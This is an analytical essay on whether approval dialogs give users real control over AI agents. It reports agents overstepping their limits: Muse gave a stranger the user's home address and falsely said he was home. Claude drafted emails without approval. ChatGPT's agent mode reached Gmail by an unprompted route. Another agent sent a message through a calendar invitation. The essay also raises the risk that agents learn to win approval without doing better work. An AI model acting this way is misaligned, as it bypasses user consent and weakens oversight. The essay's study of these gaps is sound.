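Muse accepted a low offer, agreed to a pickup and sent the address when the buyer asked. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that the buyer drove 30 minutes to Robb's home. Robb was out, but at 9:27 his account automatically replied to the buyer, "Yep I'm here!" The buyer waited and left angry. Muse told Robb what had happened only after the buyer had left.

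Muse's report was fairly accurate. It admitted that the automatic reply was false and suggested that it stop claiming Robb was home when it couldn't verify this. When Robb told it not to agree to another pickup without checking with him, it apologized, but nothing in the exchange guaranteed that it would check with him next time.

The three mistakes became irreversible at different times. Robb could have backed out of the low price at any time before handing over the keyboard. He could have prevented the wasted trip by cancelling before the buyer set off. He could not undo the disclosure of his address once the buyer had read the message. Robb said he was lucky to live in an apartment building with security. The Los Angeles Times reports that he and the buyer later made amends and that Meta contacted him to discuss what went wrong.

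A complete audit log would have helped Meta find out why Muse sent the address and could have led to a rule that holds any message containing a user's home address until the user approves it. If Robb had received an alert from the log within a minute, he might have saved the buyer the drive, but a stranger would still have known where he lived.

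## Do approval dialogs give false reassurance?

Critics of approval dialogs make three complaints. Users may feel more in control of an agent than they are. The dialog may cover fewer actions than its settings suggest. Clicking "Approve" may shift blame for a bad action from the company that built the agent to the user. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a user could read every prompt carefully while the agent reaches their mailbox by a route that never triggers one. Or the dialog could cover every route, and the user could approve each prompt without reading it.

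Researchers have directly observed gaps in coverage with agents connected to Gmail. The other two complaints rest more on argument and on evidence from related situations.

### Do users feel more in control than they are?

Measuring false reassurance requires comparing the share of bad actions a person expects to stop with the share they actually stop. Studies of approval prompts have mostly measured only the share stopped. Participants in Yan's study gave high ratings for control, although those asked to approve every action still let through about 40% of the overreach. These ratings don't show how much overreach participants expected to stop, however, and some may have been content with what they allowed, in which case their sense of control was accurate.

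In a related study, most of the programmers who missed a silent defect in an agent's code were confident in that code, but they were judging finished work and had no approval prompt. Practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues rated their attention to permissions higher than their answers about reading individual requests suggested.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the gap will grow, because supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. It builds on what Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: as a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, yet still has to step in when something unusual happens. If a consultant's agent has handled contract questions for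 three months, the consultant may no longer remember which version each client has, and a prompt that shows the attachment's date would then help much less.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. If a developer counts approvals as a sign that the agent did well, training may favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, because tired users approve those most readily. The agent would then become better at getting approval without becoming better at the task.

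One objection to the claim that approval dialogs give false reassurance is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize steps in a plan that is still unfolding. This reply is convincing for a long coding session but less so for a client email, where the prompt can show the finished message for the user to judge, much like a search result.

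One of the paper's proposals, planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the user catches them, could supply the missing measurement. If a company also asked users beforehand how many errors they expected to catch, it could compare that number with how many they caught. For email, the software would have to prevent planted messages from being sent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the scores to judge staff.

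Overconfidence matters because it affects what people delegate. Suppose the consultant expects to catch 90% of bad client emails but catches 60%, as Yan's participants did. Under the earlier assumptions (one email in 100 is wrong, and each error does $200 of harm), the consultant expects reviewing and missed errors to cost 33 cents per email, but they cost 93 cents. If delegating a short reply saves 50 cents of writing time, the consultant expects to gain 17 cents but loses 43. A consultant who knew the actual catch rate would write that reply personally.

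### What the dialog leaves out

Michael and Roesner provide the most direct evidence on coverage. In late May and early June 2026, they tested five commercial agents: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, and the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex. They gave each agent a clean environment and a new account, and granted it a few permissions where the product allowed it. They then asked the agent to do tasks those permissions covered, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated this under each setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had really lost access.

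In three of the products, the behavior differed from what a user could reasonably have expected.

| Product | What a user might expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Under "Needs approval", every new draft waits for a click | Claude sometimes created a draft without asking |
| ChatGPT | The agent asks before using Gmail, as it does in chat mode | Agent mode opened Gmail in its remote browser without asking |
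| Claude Cowork | Starting a new task ends the agent's permission to delete files in a folder | The old session kept the permission and could use it when the user reopened it |

When the researchers asked Claude why it had created the draft, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence, but the browser's log was consistent with Claude's answer. Michael and Roesner conclude that the product sometimes used an automated reviewer without telling the user. Users couldn't turn off this automated review without blocking drafts entirely. The behavior still occurred in July, and the researchers reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

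The harm in this case was small, because the researchers report only an unapproved draft, which affects nobody until someone sends it. But a consultant who saw prompts for most drafts would naturally assume that the setting covered all of them. A more accurate name for the setting would be "Claude decides when to ask."

In the ChatGPT case, the two modes reached the same mailbox by different routes. Only chat mode's Gmail connection had permission settings, and those settings offered no way to approve actions in advance. Strict prompts on one route can make a route without prompts more dangerous, because a user who has answered ten prompts has good reason to think that every action will trigger one.

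Codex made its automated reviewer more visible to users, through a setting that was off by default. Once a user turned it on, the reviewer covered every tool in the session, so the user couldn't have it review file edits while personally approving outgoing messages.

Agents can also find routes that no designer considered. In comments to the US government on agent security, Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that has no access to email but discovers it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. If a consultant had set email to "ask" and calendar changes to "allow", the client would receive the message without the consultant seeing a prompt. In another example, a user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning only that person's recent messages. The agent deletes both groups. A prompt that showed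 the number of messages would probably reveal the misunderstanding, but one that only repeated the user's wording wouldn't.

Since the tests, OpenAI has launched Dots and Anthropic has made auto mode the default in most Claude apps. Neither change shows whether "Needs approval" now holds every draft. Michael and Roesner give the date of their report to Anthropic but mention no fix. They caution that they could observe these products only from the outside, and that an agent may behave differently from one run to the next.

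Academic proposals don't yet offer a full replacement. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, 12 reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by letting users write them in plain language. Eleven define their rules with formal methods, which leave less room for interpretation, and 12 enforce them without relying on a model's judgment. None does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. The commercial agents, apart from Cowork, did better on this. If the consultant decided halfway through a long task that an agent should no longer share files, most of the research systems would offer no clear way to withdraw that permission.

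### Who takes the blame

Suppose the agent sends a client last year's contract, and the log records "approved by user, 10:14". The entry is good evidence that someone pressed a button on the consultant's phone or computer at that time. By itself, it doesn't show what was on the screen, whether the attachment's date was visible, or whether the message sent was the one in the prompt.

A fuller record could help either the company or the consultant. If the prompt showed the old date and the consultant approved it anyway, the company has a reasonable defense. If the prompt showed this year's contract and the software sent last year's, the software was at fault. The company usually writes and stores the log, so the consultant should be able to download a copy before any dispute begins. Unless the log distinguishes them, a click, a standing rule and a permission that a model inferred could all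 be recorded as "approved".

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can settle on the nearest person when an automated system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which public accounts stressed the operators' errors more than the systems that had confused them.

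The consultant is in a similar position, with less training than a pilot. The agent chose the file and wrote the message, and the company decided what the prompt would show, but the consultant made the last visible decision. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of overseeing agents now falls almost entirely on users, because companies tell them to double-check results but don't give them good ways to do it. They recommend that the person who approves an agent's work not be someone who benefits from approving it. A company can give the job to a different employee, but a consultant who works alone has to review the same errand they want finished.

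A dialog could shift blame in this way, but these sources don't show how often that happens. Elish studied accidents in other industries, and Mitchell and colleagues didn't examine disputes between users and agent companies. A company may also add a dialog to prevent harm and later find the record useful in court, so the dialog's usefulness as a legal defense doesn't prove why the company built it.

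### Is an approved payment authorized?

Payments have more definite rules, although lawmakers wrote them before AI agents could shop. Whether a consumer authorized a payment matters because they are usually entitled to a refund if they didn't, but may have to rely on the seller if they authorized a bad purchase.

In the United States, the rules depend on the type of payment. For debit cards and bank transfers from a consumer's account, Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorized if someone else started it without authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. An exception applies if the consumer gave that person the card or login. Under the official commentary, a consumer who lends a debit card to a relative is liable even if the relative spends more than they agreed, until the consumer tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission.

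This rule is hard to apply to an AI agent because it refers to a "person". A bank could argue that the agent is the consumer's tool, so the consumer made the payment. It could also compare the agent to the relative with the borrowed card. Under either argument, a consumer who approved an $80 ticket would have trouble calling the payment unauthorized. If the agent then bought a $300 seat with the same debit card, the comparison with the relative would favor the bank.

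US law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. But use counts as unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and giving an agent the card number may create at least apparent authority. Cardholders have a separate right to dispute billing errors, such as a charge for something that never arrived.

In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. For most online payments, the bank must also check the payer's identity and tie the approval to a specific amount and payee. If the consultant approves €80 to a named seller with a fingerprint, that payment is very probably authorized, even if the agent picked the wrong night. A charge of €300 would go beyond what the consultant approved.

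EU law also limits what a log can prove. When a customer denies authorizing a payment, the bank's record that someone used the card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized it. But a customer who was grossly negligent with a card or password can lose protection, and a bank might argue that giving an agent a banking password was grossly negligent. In November 2025, EU negotiators reached a provisional deal to replace these rules, so the details may change.

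Under both systems, the safest approval for the consultant is one that names the seller and the total and creates a record of both, as ChatGPT Wallet does for purchases. A general permission to "buy what you need" gives the agent more freedom but leaves the consultant with a weaker case if the agent spends too much. Neither system treats a purchase for the wrong night as an unauthorized payment, because a payment is authorized if the consumer consented to it, even if they misunderstood the purchase.

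### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act addresses weak oversight more directly, but mostly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

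An assistant that handles email, calendars and ordinary shopping normally falls outside these rules. But if the consultant had it rank job applicants from their emails, it would be doing work on the high-risk list.

The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026, for the listed uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2, 2027, at the latest for those uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

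The Act works against the moral crumple zone for the systems it covers. A developer can't meet the design duty by just adding an "Approve" button and leaving the rest to the user, and an organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. But the Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate for reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules list what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision.

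### What companies told the US government

NIST, the US federal agency for technical standards, sought views on agent security in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published on January 8, 2026. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive replies. Several companies, including Docusign and Okta, wanted human approval to depend on the stakes. Docusign gave the example of a $1 million contract renewal that goes through without a checkpoint. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption.

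Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity all told the government that people shouldn't be asked to approve every action, but they proposed different ways to choose which actions to show them.

Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. It cited the approval feature in Copilot Studio, its software for building agents, as an example.

Anthropic called per-action approval "an important backstop today" but warned of "consent fatigue" when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. It wants oversight to move toward reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions and having the model ask when it is unsure, while keeping approval where it still helps. It reports that Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate on the simplest ones. This shows that Claude asks more when the work is harder. It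 doesn't show that Claude asks before the actions most likely to be wrong, since an agent can be wrong without being unsure.

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and sells agents, published its reply as a paper, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. In it, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that asking users for confirmation can reduce harmful actions, but say that frequent prompts lead people to approve without careful review. They suggest letting users set an acceptable level of risk and having the agent ask only when it estimates that an action exceeds that level. They also suggest periodic summaries of what the agent did and the risks involved.

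A risk setting could also give false reassurance. The consultant would choose "low risk", but the software would classify the actions, and it might classify an ordinary-looking reply to a client as low-risk. The summaries would help by showing the consultant which actions had gone ahead without a prompt. The consultant could then set the software to prompt before replying to clients.

All three companies sell agents, and fewer interruptions make their products more attractive. But their concern about fatigue fits the experiments described earlier, in which people missed many bad actions.

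US guidance defines a security incident partly by whether someone acted "without lawful authority". In its reply, Anthropic points out that an agent using access its owner granted arguably has that authority, even when it does something the owner never wanted. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that Microsoft also thinks the definitions fit poorly when an authorized agent causes harm. If the consultant's agent leaked a contract through a permission the consultant had approved, a company following the current definition might not count the leak as an incident, and its developers could miss a chance to learn from it.

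Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that courts would treat a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, even if following it were voluntary. A standard that required only an approval dialog would therefore give companies an easy legal defense. Requiring test results, such as the share of planted errors that users stopped, would make that defense depend on whether the dialog works.

### What a dialog can still do

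Even a weak approval dialog can prevent some disasters. Suppose one client email in 100,000 would do $50,000 of harm, for instance by sending a client's trade secrets to a competitor. If the consultant catches 14% of such emails, the prompt saves an average of seven cents per email from this danger alone, slightly more than the five cents of time assumed earlier. These numbers are invented, and if the catch rate fell below 10%, the prompt would cost more than it saved.

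A prompt also tells the user what is about to happen. A consultant who approves a reply at 10:14 knows it went out and may notice a mistake at 10:20, early enough to call the client. If Muse had asked Matt Robb before giving a buyer his home address, he might have approved without thinking, but he could have refused, and he would have known that a stranger might turn up at his door.

Approval dialogs can also make engineers more careful. To show the user an email's recipient and attachment before it goes out, engineers have to find every way the agent can send email and add a pause there. This benefit is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it. A dialog could also make engineers less careful, for example if they leave out a firm spending limit because the user will see the price anyway.

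The strongest reason to keep the dialog is that its usual replacement gives users less control. In the products that Michael and Roesner tested, the main alternative to frequent prompts was an automated reviewer that users could barely adjust. Such a reviewer may catch more of the dangerous actions than a tired person, but it has no information about the consultant's promise to a client not to discuss prices by email. Despite their criticism, Mitchell and colleagues want to keep people involved in these decisions. They recommend explicit checks that offer the user alternatives before consequential steps, and reviews of related actions in one batch.

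Designers can make a dialog less misleading by stating its limits next to the setting. For example, the text could read, "This covers messages sent through your Gmail connection. It does not cover the agent's browser." The consultant could then turn off the browser's access to the mailbox, or at least stop assuming that a morning without prompts meant the agent had sent nothing.
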